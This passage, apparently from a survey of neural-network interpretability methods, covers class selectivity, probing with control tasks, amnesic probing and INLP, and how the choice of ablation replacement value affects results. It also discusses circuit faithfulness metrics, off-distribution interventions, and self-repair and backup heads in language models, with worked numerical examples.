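A network could also keep its selectivity under the penalty by spreading its response to a class over several units. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the combination of units with the highest possible selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. The penalty had therefore reduced selectivity in most of the network, but perhaps not in the layers closest to the output.

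They concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is compatible with the bed unit result. A network trained under the penalty can learn to recognise bedrooms another way, much as DETR could learn its task without an encoder, but an ordinary network may still rely on its bed unit.

### A call for hypotheses that can fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos argued that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition and too rarely made claims that an experiment could refute. One of their examples was saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of an image that determined a network's answer. Other researchers had replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and found that several saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps looked sensible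 because they traced the edges of objects, which an edge detector can do without a network.

Leavitt and Morcos showed how to make claims about selective units testable. The claim that such units are "the foundation" of a network's function is too vague to test. The claim that they exist is testable, but a network could contain selective units without using them. A better hypothesis is that accuracy will fall when researchers delete them. The strongest version Leavitt and Morcos give predicts how much accuracy will fall and on which images. Deleting units that respond to curves should lower accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to how selective the units are. This version also includes an alternative hypothesis. If the network represents curves by combinations of units, deleting such a combination should do more damage than deleting single units. Both the overall and the class-by-class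 results on selectivity can help test a hypothesis this specific, whereas the claim that selective units are "important" could be consistent with either.

Researchers have only partly followed the advice. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), researchers who intervene on networks state testable hypotheses more often than other researchers do, but most of these hypotheses are only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

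### Selectivity combined with activity

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, suspected that selectivity predicted damage poorly because it needed to be combined with a measure of how active a unit is. The index that Morcos and colleagues used is a ratio, so it does not reflect the size of a unit's activations. A unit that averages 10 for the class that activates it most and 1 for the others scores 9/11 = 0.82, and so does a unit that averages 0.010 and 0.001. Setting the second unit to zero removes a signal a thousand times smaller.

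Hayne and colleagues studied four image classifiers, including AlexNet. For each class and layer, they sorted units by their average activity overall and by how much more active they were, on average, for that class than for other classes. They divided the units into a four-by-four grid with the same number in each cell, so that every lesion within a layer was the same size. They then deleted the units in one cell at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 possible answers.

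In all four networks, deleting the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage. In AlexNet, it usually did far more damage than deleting neighbouring cells. Deleting this cell from the third convolutional layer lowered the correct answer "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, though for the junco, a small bird, no deletion in any layer lowered the correct answer by more than 60 places. The pattern was less clear in the two more recent designs, where other cells also mattered.

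Deleting very active units changes a layer's output more, so some of this damage may have been general. The grid partly controls for this because it also contains cells of active but unselective units, and deleting those did little harm in AlexNet. In MobileNetV2, one of the newer networks, active units were important whether or not they were selective, so general damage is harder to rule out there.

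Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each cell to identify the class. Probes did well on the units that responded most strongly to the class, but also on those that responded much more to other classes. A unit that becomes inactive for juncos, for example, is informative about juncos. Yet deleting this second group of units did not impair the network's recognition of the class, even though probes could use them to identify it.

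### What a successful probe has learned

Researchers studying language models had already faced the problem of distinguishing the information a probe finds from the information a network uses. They had trained probes to read grammatical properties from a model's activations, and took high accuracy as a sign that the model had learned grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that the probe, rather than the model, might have learned the grammar. If an activation reveals which word the model is reading, a flexible probe can memorise each word's usual part of speech, just as it could memorise any other label.

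Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. In the real task, a probe assigned each word one of 45 parts of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. In the control task, they randomly gave each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 labels and used it every time the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Representing these labels would not help a language model predict text, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the label for each word. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which is unrelated to the class selectivity of a unit.

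They probed ELMo, a language model released in 2018.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network limited to 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were equally accurate on the real task, but the unrestricted neural network learned the meaningless labels almost as well. Its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real task is therefore little evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. High accuracy was also possible without fully trained weights, since a linear probe reached 96.3 percent on the activations of a version of ELMo whose upper layers had random weights.

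Later researchers questioned how much the difference between the two accuracies can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb but always keeps the same random label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that ranked as the most trustworthy on other tests reached 74.48 percent accuracy on random labels, which made it the least trustworthy by this measure. Researchers still use random labels, but now adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help it answer directly. Earlier activations help more often, so a probe could succeed from position alone. To control for this, the researchers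 shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Control tasks can show that a probe has not simply memorised its labels, but testing whether the network uses the information the probe decodes requires a lesion.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, combined probes with lesions to test whether a language model uses properties such as part of speech to predict words. They removed properties by iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows:

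1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation the directions that the classifier relies on.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until it does at most one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

For a property with two values, each round removes a single direction. *Null It Out* (2020), which introduced the method, explains that one round is rarely enough because several directions can each carry part of the information. Suppose a property shifts two units of a layer, one reliably and the other noisily. The first classifier will depend mainly on the reliable unit. After that direction is removed, a second classifier can still do better than chance using the noisy one.

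Elazar and colleagues applied INLP to the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google whose activations have 768 dimensions, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. They added two controls. The first removed the same number of random directions, an early form of the rank-matched controls that researchers now use on subspaces of language models. The second restored the property by attaching each word's correct label, as a short vector, to its lesioned activation and retraining only the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage. The table gives their results for ordinary text, in which BERT can see the word it has to predict.

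| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Intact model | Random directions removed | Property removed | Property restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (such as subject) | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
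| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

*All columns except the second are percentages. The last four give the accuracy of word prediction.*

Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points, the largest drop for any of the properties, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, a difference of only 5. The difference is 44 points for parts of speech with 45 labels, 28 for those with 12 labels, and 9 for names. These differences can't be ranked either, because the random lesion for grammatical relations left only 12 points of accuracy for the targeted lesion to remove. Elazar and colleagues also decline to rank the properties, because the lesions differ in size.

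Elazar and colleagues repeated the experiment while hiding the word BERT had to predict, as in its training. For grammatical relations, both lesions reduced accuracy to exactly 4.67 percent. INLP had nominally removed 820 directions, more than the 768 that exist, so both lesions had probably erased the whole activation. Under their rule, equal damage means no evidence that the model uses the property, but a lesion that removes everything could not have provided such evidence.

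The restoration check also indicates that INLP removed other useful information along with grammatical relations, because accuracy recovered to only 73.8 percent. For parts of speech with 12 labels, accuracy rose above that of the intact model. Elazar and colleagues found that adding the labels to undamaged activations and retraining raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so full recovery would mean about 97 or 98 percent rather than 94. Even full recovery does not prove that the lesion removed only the property, because the retrained output layer may compensate for other losses.

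Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which assign random labels to words, would not have worked as a comparison here. To remove those labels, INLP has to remove much of the information that distinguishes one word from another, and BERT needs that information to predict words. Any large drop in performance would therefore be hard to interpret.

As with the bed unit, the average concealed large differences, here between parts of speech. When the word was hidden from the model, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy on conjunctions such as "and" from 78 to 4 percent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34 percent. The lesioned model often put nouns and verbs where small grammatical words belonged.

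### Decodable but unused

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that a probe can read but the model does not seem to use. Probes found the start of a phrase with 85 percent accuracy, against 59 percent for always guessing the most common label, yet removing this information from the model's representations of ordinary text did no harm. Across the six properties, the correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a relation, but they do show that a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of a property's importance.

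The finding applies only to the last layer. When Elazar and colleagues removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers, with the word hidden, BERT's predictions got worse, so the model may use the boundaries earlier but not in the last layer. INLP also removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. After Elazar and colleagues removed parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers could still recover most of them from ordinary text. BERT must have kept the information in a form that the linear classifiers missed.

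Later researchers kept the distinction between decodable and used information but criticized INLP. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, based on the average activations of each group, hid the gender of words about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed other relations between words less. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated amnesic probing with this projection and with LEACE, another precise method for removing linear information. In two of three cases, INLP did less damage than removing random directions, which by the original rule means there is no evidence that the model uses the property. This did not happen with either of the newer methods, and after both of them the model recovered better when the researchers restored the property. The individual conclusions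 reached with INLP are therefore less reliable than the method of comparing a targeted removal with a random one.

A small effect can also mean that the removal failed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers removed the directions that distinguish languages from the activations of several language models. In three of the models, the information remained. A newly trained probe still identified the language more than 99.7 percent of the time, even though the original probe's accuracy had fallen to between 24 and 36 percent. *Refit the Probe* (2026) therefore recommends training a new probe after every such lesion, before interpreting its effect. When its experiments erased the whole subspace instead of one direction, the models did prove to depend on the information.

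Even so, information that a probe can decode from a model is not necessarily information the model uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a language model a deceptive prompt and compares the 16 features most closely aligned with a probe's direction against a set that the model also uses to produce its answer. Deleting the 16 changed the probe's reading more than deleting the other set did, but changed the model's answers far less.

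## Replacement values and compensation, 2021 to 2026

Unlike a surgical lesion in a brain, a lesion in a network must replace what it removes, because later layers still take a value from that component as input. In the image classifiers that Morcos and colleagues studied, substituting zero did less harm than substituting the component's average activity, but in language models zero usually does more harm. A badly chosen replacement can make a component look more important than it is. Later layers can also compensate for the lesion, which makes an important component look dispensable.

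### Substitutes for a missing output

The common replacement values test different things. In the table, C(x) is the component's output for an input x, and X′ is another input drawn at random from the same set.

| Ablation | Replacement for C(x) | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | How well does the network do when the component contributes nothing? |
| Mean | E[C(X′)], the average output over the set | How much does the network lose without the variation in the component's output? |
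| Resample | C(X′) | What happens when the component sends the signal for an unrelated input? |
| Counterfactual | C(x̃), where x̃ is x with one relevant detail changed | How much does the answer depend on that detail by way of this component? |
| Optimal | a*, the constant with the smallest expected loss | How well could the network do if the component's output could not vary with the input? |

The answers can be far apart. Suppose a component outputs 4 for half of all inputs and 6 for the other half. The next part of the network copies whatever value it receives, and its loss is the squared difference between the copy and the component's true output. The intact network has a loss of 0, and the lesions have these average losses:

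- Zero ablation costs (4² + 6²)/2 = 26.
- Mean ablation inserts 5 and costs (1² + 1²)/2 = 1.
- Resample ablation inserts the right value half of the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so it costs (0² + 2²)/2 = 2.
- Optimal ablation also inserts 5, since no constant does better, and costs 1.

For any constant a, the expected loss is

E[(a − C)²] = Var(C) + (a − 5)² = 1 + (a − 5)²

The loss of 1 under mean ablation comes from removing the information about whether the value is 4 or 6, which is all the information the component supplies. The other 25 points of the loss under zero ablation come from the distance between 0 and 5, which has little to do with the component's function. If the component output 104 or 106 and the next part subtracted 100, the network would behave the same, but the loss under zero ablation would be 105² + 1 = 11,026. Resampling gives a higher loss than using the mean because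 a random value can be off by 2, while the mean is always off by 1.

The mean is not always the best constant to substitute for a component's output, because an average of normal values may not itself be a normal value. Suppose a component outputs −1 or 1 equally often and the next part squares it. The result is always 1, so the network makes no use of the difference. Resampling the output, or replacing it with the constant 1, correctly leaves the result unchanged. Mean ablation inserts 0, which the component never outputs, and changes the result from 1 to 0.

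### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, ask how well a model could have done without a given component. In their account, a replacement value can harm performance in two ways, deletion and spoofing, and only the harm from deletion measures the component's importance. Deletion is the loss of whatever the component's output conveyed about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training.

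They therefore replace the component's output with the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[loss(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact model's prediction, and M(X, a) is its prediction when a replaces the component's output. The loss thus measures departures from the intact model's prediction rather than from the right answer. Li and Janson find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

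No input-independent substitute has a lower expected loss than the best constant, a*. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the component's output is replaced with the constant a. Zero ablation has the loss g(0), and mean ablation has g at the mean, so neither can be lower than the minimum, g(a*). Resampling draws a random value A that is independent of the input, so its expected loss is the average of g(A), which also cannot be lower than g(a*). All these methods delete everything the component conveyed about the input, so any loss above g(a*) must come from spoofing. In the example with 4 and 6, spoofing accounts for 25 points under zero ablation and 1 point under resampling.

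To measure the excess in practice, Li and Janson ablated single attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small. The task was indirect-object identification, in which the model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the name that appeared only once. For the counterfactual ablation, they took activations from the same sentence with different, randomly chosen names.

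| Ablation | Loss under optimal ablation as a share of the loss under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

By this estimate, nearly nine tenths of the damage from setting a typical component to zero came from using zero as the replacement value rather than from losing the component. The ranking of components also changed, so a researcher who lists the most important heads may get a different list depending on the replacement value.

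The choice of replacement value also affects where researchers locate stored facts. In a common method, they corrupt the name of a subject such as the Eiffel Tower, then restore one part of the model at a time to see which part brings back the right answer. They usually corrupt the name with random noise. Li and Janson instead replaced it with an optimal constant in GPT-2 XL. Restoring the best window of five attention layers at the last token then recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2 percent under noise. Windows around layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 percent with the constant and 7.0 percent with noise.

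Optimal ablation can understate a component's importance. The constant is the same for every input, but it is fitted to the whole set, so it can supply whatever the inputs have in common. If every prompt calls for a name and the constant makes names more likely, a component that signals that a name is due will look unimportant. The problem may be greater when researchers ablate everything outside a circuit, because they then fit many constants at once, and the constants may account for some of the circuit's success.

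Li and Janson read the low losses more favourably, as evidence that small circuits explain more than earlier measurements suggested. They point to two circuits that researchers worked out by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had losses only 29 and 42 percent lower than the handmade ones. Under the other methods, automatic searches found smaller circuits with losses 70 to 85 percent lower. If the handmade circuits are roughly right, a good measure should not place them as far below the best as the other methods do. This argument uses the handmade circuits as a standard, but the scores that made them credible also depend on the ablation method.

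### Scores for the same circuit

To test a circuit for sufficiency, researchers measure its faithfulness, the degree to which it reproduces the full model's behaviour without the parts outside it. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices in such a test besides the score itself:

- the size of the parts
- whether to ablate whole parts or single connections between them
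- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a normal run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

Their main case was the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues had described in GPT-2 small in 2022. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured how far the right name's logit exceeded the other name's. They then replaced the output of each attention head outside the circuit with that head's mean output over sentences containing three different names. The average difference between the two logits was 87 percent of the difference in the full model.

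Miller and colleagues repeated the test with variations. Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean, and ablating at every token position gave lower scores than ablating only at positions outside the circuit. Cutting single connections instead of whole heads raised the scores. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' specification, with particular connections at particular positions, had a median well above 100 percent, so the isolated circuit gave the right name a larger lead than the full model did. Scores on single prompts ranged from below zero to tens of thousands of percent, so an average near 100 percent can hide errors in both directions.

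The score also depends on whether averaging comes before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's lead is 1 on one prompt and 4 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 2/2.5, or 80 percent. Averaging the percentages for the two prompts, 200 and 50, gives 125 percent. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores on the same data.

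The largest change came in a circuit that recalls which of three sports a famous player plays. Other researchers had tested it by mean ablation. When Miller and colleagues instead resampled activations from another player's prompt, the circuit's accuracy fell to zero. This does not refute the circuit, because a model with no information about the player can still guess among three sports, while the resampled activations push it toward a particular wrong one. When Miller and colleagues ablated the circuit itself, performance collapsed with either method, which supports the original claim that the model recalls the sport there.

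To test a case with a known answer, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights are written by a compiler to carry out a given program. One such program reports, at each position in a text, what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. The program uses only positional information from one of the network's connections. Resampling makes this connection appear unnecessary because positions are the same in every text, while zero ablation removes the information and makes the connection appear necessary. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation but searched for it by resampling, and their three search methods seemed to fail. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling and had all three methods ablate connections, every method recovered it perfectly.

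Miller and colleagues concluded that a set of prompts does not determine a best circuit, because the ablation is part of the task. In indirect object identification, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include the components that predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that prediction, so the circuit needs only the components that select which name.

One critic replied that a sufficiently clear question does determine the right ablation. A researcher asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch needs zero ablation, one asking about typical behaviour needs an average over resampled inputs, and one concerned with rare failures needs the worst substitute rather than a typical one. The other side answered that they had meant much the same. The exchange also showed that the term "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless the researcher says which inputs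 to average over. For example, an average over general web text would remove the signal that a name should come next, much as zero ablation does.

The critic seems right about the choice between zero, mean and resampling, since each corresponds to a question a researcher can state in advance. But this does not justify published scores for which nobody stated the question. It also does not settle every decision, because a question about typical behaviour is compatible with either way of averaging percentages.

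Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in 2022, uses the hypothesis under test to choose the replacement activations. If the hypothesis is that a component responds only to whether two names match, then any two inputs that agree on this should be interchangeable for that component. The researcher swaps in activations from such inputs throughout the network and checks that performance stays about the same. The full procedure treats every path from input to output separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so it often requires too much computation to run.

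### Effects that the intervention creates

In subspace patching, researchers replace only an activation's component along a chosen direction v with the value from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) that this can produce exactly the expected change in behaviour even though the network does not normally use that direction.

A network with three hidden units is enough to reproduce the problem. For an input x, let the hidden units be h = (x, 0, x) and the output be 2h₂ + h₃, which always equals x. The third unit does all the work. The first unit varies with the input but has no connection to the output. The second has a strong connection to the output but is always zero, so it forms a dormant pathway. Now take the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the first two units. To patch from x = 1 to x′ = 3:

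1. The activation for x is (1, 0, 1), and the activation for x′ is (3, 0, 3).
2. Their difference along v is √2, and adding √2·v to the first activation gives (2, 1, 1).
3. The output is now 2·1 + 1 = 3, exactly the output for x′.

Only the intervention connected the first unit, which supplied the information, to the second, which influenced the output, so the result wrongly suggests that v carries the value of x to the output. An ordinary lesion has the same problem. Subtracting the component of h along v gives (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output falls to −x + x = 0 for every input. A researcher would wrongly conclude that v is necessary for the whole computation.

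Patching the first unit alone has no effect, and neither does patching the second, whose value is zero on both inputs. Makelov and colleagues recommend this sort of check, splitting a direction into a part that the next weights map to zero and a part that can affect their output. In GPT-2 small, they found a direction in an MLP layer that strongly affected indirect-object identification when patched, although the layer as a whole did not appear to matter for the task. Most of the effect disappeared when they removed the part that the layer's output weights map to zero.

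In a January 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues accepted the mathematics but rejected the word "illusion". The directions in good explanations can also include a part that later weights ignore, so the check would reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues considered sound. The reply also attributed the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. Failing the check is therefore weaker evidence against any single direction, but the problem in the three-unit example can still occur. In that example, the intervention creates an activation, (2, 1, 1), that no input produces.

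Grant, Han and colleagues showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. They called a divergence harmless if it changes the activation only in ways that later computation ignores, and pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural inputs leave dormant. They proposed adding a penalty when training interventions to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. This makes pernicious divergence less likely but cannot rule it out.

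Researchers can also measure how far a given ablation has strayed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place every substitute for a component on a single scale. They pair each prompt x with a partner x′ that calls for the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If the component's values for the two are a and a′, a substitute v has the dose

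λ = (a + a′ − 2v)/(a′ − a)

A dose of 1 is the component's normal value, 0 is the midpoint between the pair, and −1 is the partner's value. In the example with 4 and 6, mean ablation is a dose of 0 on every input, and the resampled values are doses of 1 or −1. Zero ablation is a dose of 5 when the true value is 4, and −5 when it is 6. So setting the component to zero amplifies its signal fivefold on half of the inputs instead of removing it, and on the other half sends the opposite signal at five times the normal strength.

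### Losses that fail to appear

The second error, in which a lesion does little damage although the component mattered, can occur even with a well-chosen substitute. In the indirect-object circuit, three "name mover" heads copy the right name into the output. When Wang and colleagues removed these heads, the model still usually gave the right name, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, did much of the copying instead. These backup heads had contributed little before the removal.

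Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In the intact model, the right name's logit is 2.57 higher than the other name's. Removing all three name movers changes this lead by only 0.28. Taken alone, that result would suggest that these heads, which write the answer, account for about a tenth of the lead.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random units and so encourages redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete played, and ablated whole layers by replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts.

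"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's answer while everything else stays fixed, which can be calculated because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is the change in that logit when the layer is ablated and all later layers are allowed to respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large, since a lesion should also disrupt the later layers that depend on the missing output.

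McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. First, a later attention layer often increased its contribution after the lesion, which they named the Hydra effect. In their examples, ablating layer 18 raised the contribution of layer 20 and left most other attention layers almost unchanged. Second, late MLP layers lower the logit of the leading answer in the intact model, and they lower it less when an ablated layer no longer raises it. At the middle layers, where these effects were strongest, the two responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

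The experiment involved whole layers and one kind of prompt, so the compensation might have been a reaction to unusually large lesions. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several families of model on text from their general training data. They define the repair as the part of the expected loss that does not appear:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

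If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly. For the same head, it could be near zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, in which case the ablation improved the prediction. A fixed correction factor for lesion results, such as adding back 70 percent, would therefore not work.

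Some of the repair involves no other component at all. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number S that grows with the size of the stream, a step called normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller. S falls to S′, and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it but this step, the logit changes by

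(S/S′ − 1) × (original logit) + (S/S′) × (change in the head's direct effect)

If a logit is 15, a head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, ablating the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The 2 percent rescaling offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30 percent of the repair of direct effects. Sparse sets of MLP neurons, which vary by prompt, account for another part because they oppose the head less once it is ablated.

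The replacement value affects this kind of repair too. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, S fell on 91 percent of the tokens where the head's direct effect was largest under resampling, 99 percent under mean ablation and 100 percent under zero ablation. Setting the output of another head in the last layer to zero sometimes raised the logit that the head had been supporting. Zero ablation can therefore exaggerate a component's importance by spoofing and understate it by shrinking the stream, and a researcher cannot tell from a single score which error is larger.

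### Joint lesions and blocked compensation

A null result from one lesion is weak evidence that a component has no function. Another component may have compensated for the loss, or the lesioned component may be a backup that contributes only when another fails. Suppose head P normally performs a task, head B is its backup, and head N is not involved.

| Heads removed | Damage |
|---|---|
| P | 1 |
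| B | 0 |
| N | 0 |
| P and B | 8 |
| P and N | 1 |

Single lesions make P look minor and do not distinguish B from N. Once P is gone, removing B does another 7 points of damage and removing N does none. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, influence on the output and single-lesion effect as an irrelevant part, so no score computed from these quantities in the intact model can tell the two apart.

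Their method measures how much the effect of removing a candidate grows once a known set of components is missing:

growth = (effect of removing the candidate after the set) − (effect of removing the candidate alone)

This takes two lesions per candidate plus two shared runs, far fewer than the combinations Fakhar and Hilgetag needed for Shapley values. It captures every interaction between the candidate and the removed set, but does not show which member of the set the candidate backs up.

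In the indirect-object circuit, Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and ranked the other 141 heads, including the eight known backups, by growth. This ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best intact-model score they compared it with and 50 percent for guessing. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because researchers had originally identified the backups by how the heads changed after the name movers were removed.

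Two further experiments are harder to explain that way. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that roughly matched the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal did and in how much it changed the output. Removing the 16 best matches did not reveal the backups, whose ranking was then slightly worse than chance. The growth was a response to the loss of the name movers in particular, not to damage of that size.

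They also blocked the compensation. After removing the name movers, they held the heads their method had selected at their values from the intact model, so these heads kept working but could not respond to the lesion. The right name's lead then fell sharply. Holding the heads fixed is more informative than removing the backups as well, because a joint lesion also destroys whatever the backups normally contribute. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if each group compensates for the loss of the other.

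A joint lesion needs its own controls, because removing eleven heads may do general damage that removing three does not. Gong and colleagues controlled for this when they extended the method to eight other models. In all eight models, adding the heads with the most growth to an incomplete circuit improved it more than adding the same number of random heads.

### Backups or counterweights

The word "backup" suggests a part that waits for a failure and then switches on. Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on. In their account, the parts that seem to compensate were already opposing the lesioned component in the intact model, and the lesion merely removes what they opposed. McGrath and colleagues had described late MLP layers in similar terms, but a single ablation cannot distinguish a switch from a steady opposition, because it tests only one substitute. Ahmad and colleagues therefore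 varied the dose λ and measured a later part's contribution E at each level. If it responds in proportion, the results should fall on a line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the part's contribution when the component's signal is at its midpoint, and γ is the strength of the coupling. A part with a negative γ is a counterweight. Suppose a component contributes 3λ to the right answer and a counterweight contributes 1 − 2λ. In the intact model, at λ = 1, they contribute 3 and −1, a total of 2. After the lesion, at λ = 0, they contribute 0 and 1, a total of 1. The lesion removes a contribution of 3, but the total falls by only 1. It looks as if a backup had supplied the other 2 points, but the counterweight followed the same rule throughout.

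Ahmad and colleagues tested the rule in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' values at three doses and fitted a line to the response of each of 81 later neurons and directions, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Of the 81, 68 had reliable slopes, 52 negative and 16 positive. When the researchers tried two doses in between, the median prediction error was 9 percent of each part's range. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights.

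These results favour a proportional response over a switch for most of the parts tested, because a switch would have produced a flat stretch followed by a rise. They are less convincing as evidence that proportional response alone explains self-repair. Intermediate doses can show that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly linear, and it levelled off beyond full reversal. The tests covered parts chosen for their vocabulary, 13 of which had no reliable slope. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation examined. Rushing and Nanda found that it might explain 30 percent, but the two studies used different tasks and measured different quantities, so both figures may be right.

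Removing the compensating part from the intact model should change nothing if that part is a dormant backup, but should improve the answer if it is a counterweight. A researcher who sees this improvement might conclude that the part is harmful, when it may only be offsetting a stronger signal from elsewhere. On either account, the effect of the first lesion understates the importance of its target.

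### Facts spread over many neurons

A function can survive a lesion because other parts compensate, or because many parts each contribute a little and none is necessary. The second seems to be true of facts in language models. Lesioning one neuron rarely makes a model lose a fact, and many researchers had taken this as a reason to stop studying individual neurons.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reconsidered that inference. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, which confirms that single lesions reveal little. But the neurons involved mostly represented concepts related to the fact. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct,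 for example, adds the token "John" both when the answer is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. A null result from switching off such a neuron would mean that the model had other ways to produce the name, even though the neuron's own contribution was easy to identify.

Researchers have also used very large lesions to estimate how many neurons a model needs at any moment. Curt Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire kept only the most active neurons for each token in one model and set the rest to zero. When they kept 7.8 percent of the neurons in the parts of the model that were active for that token, the prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for the same rise in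 loss. Within Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token because it has so many more in total.

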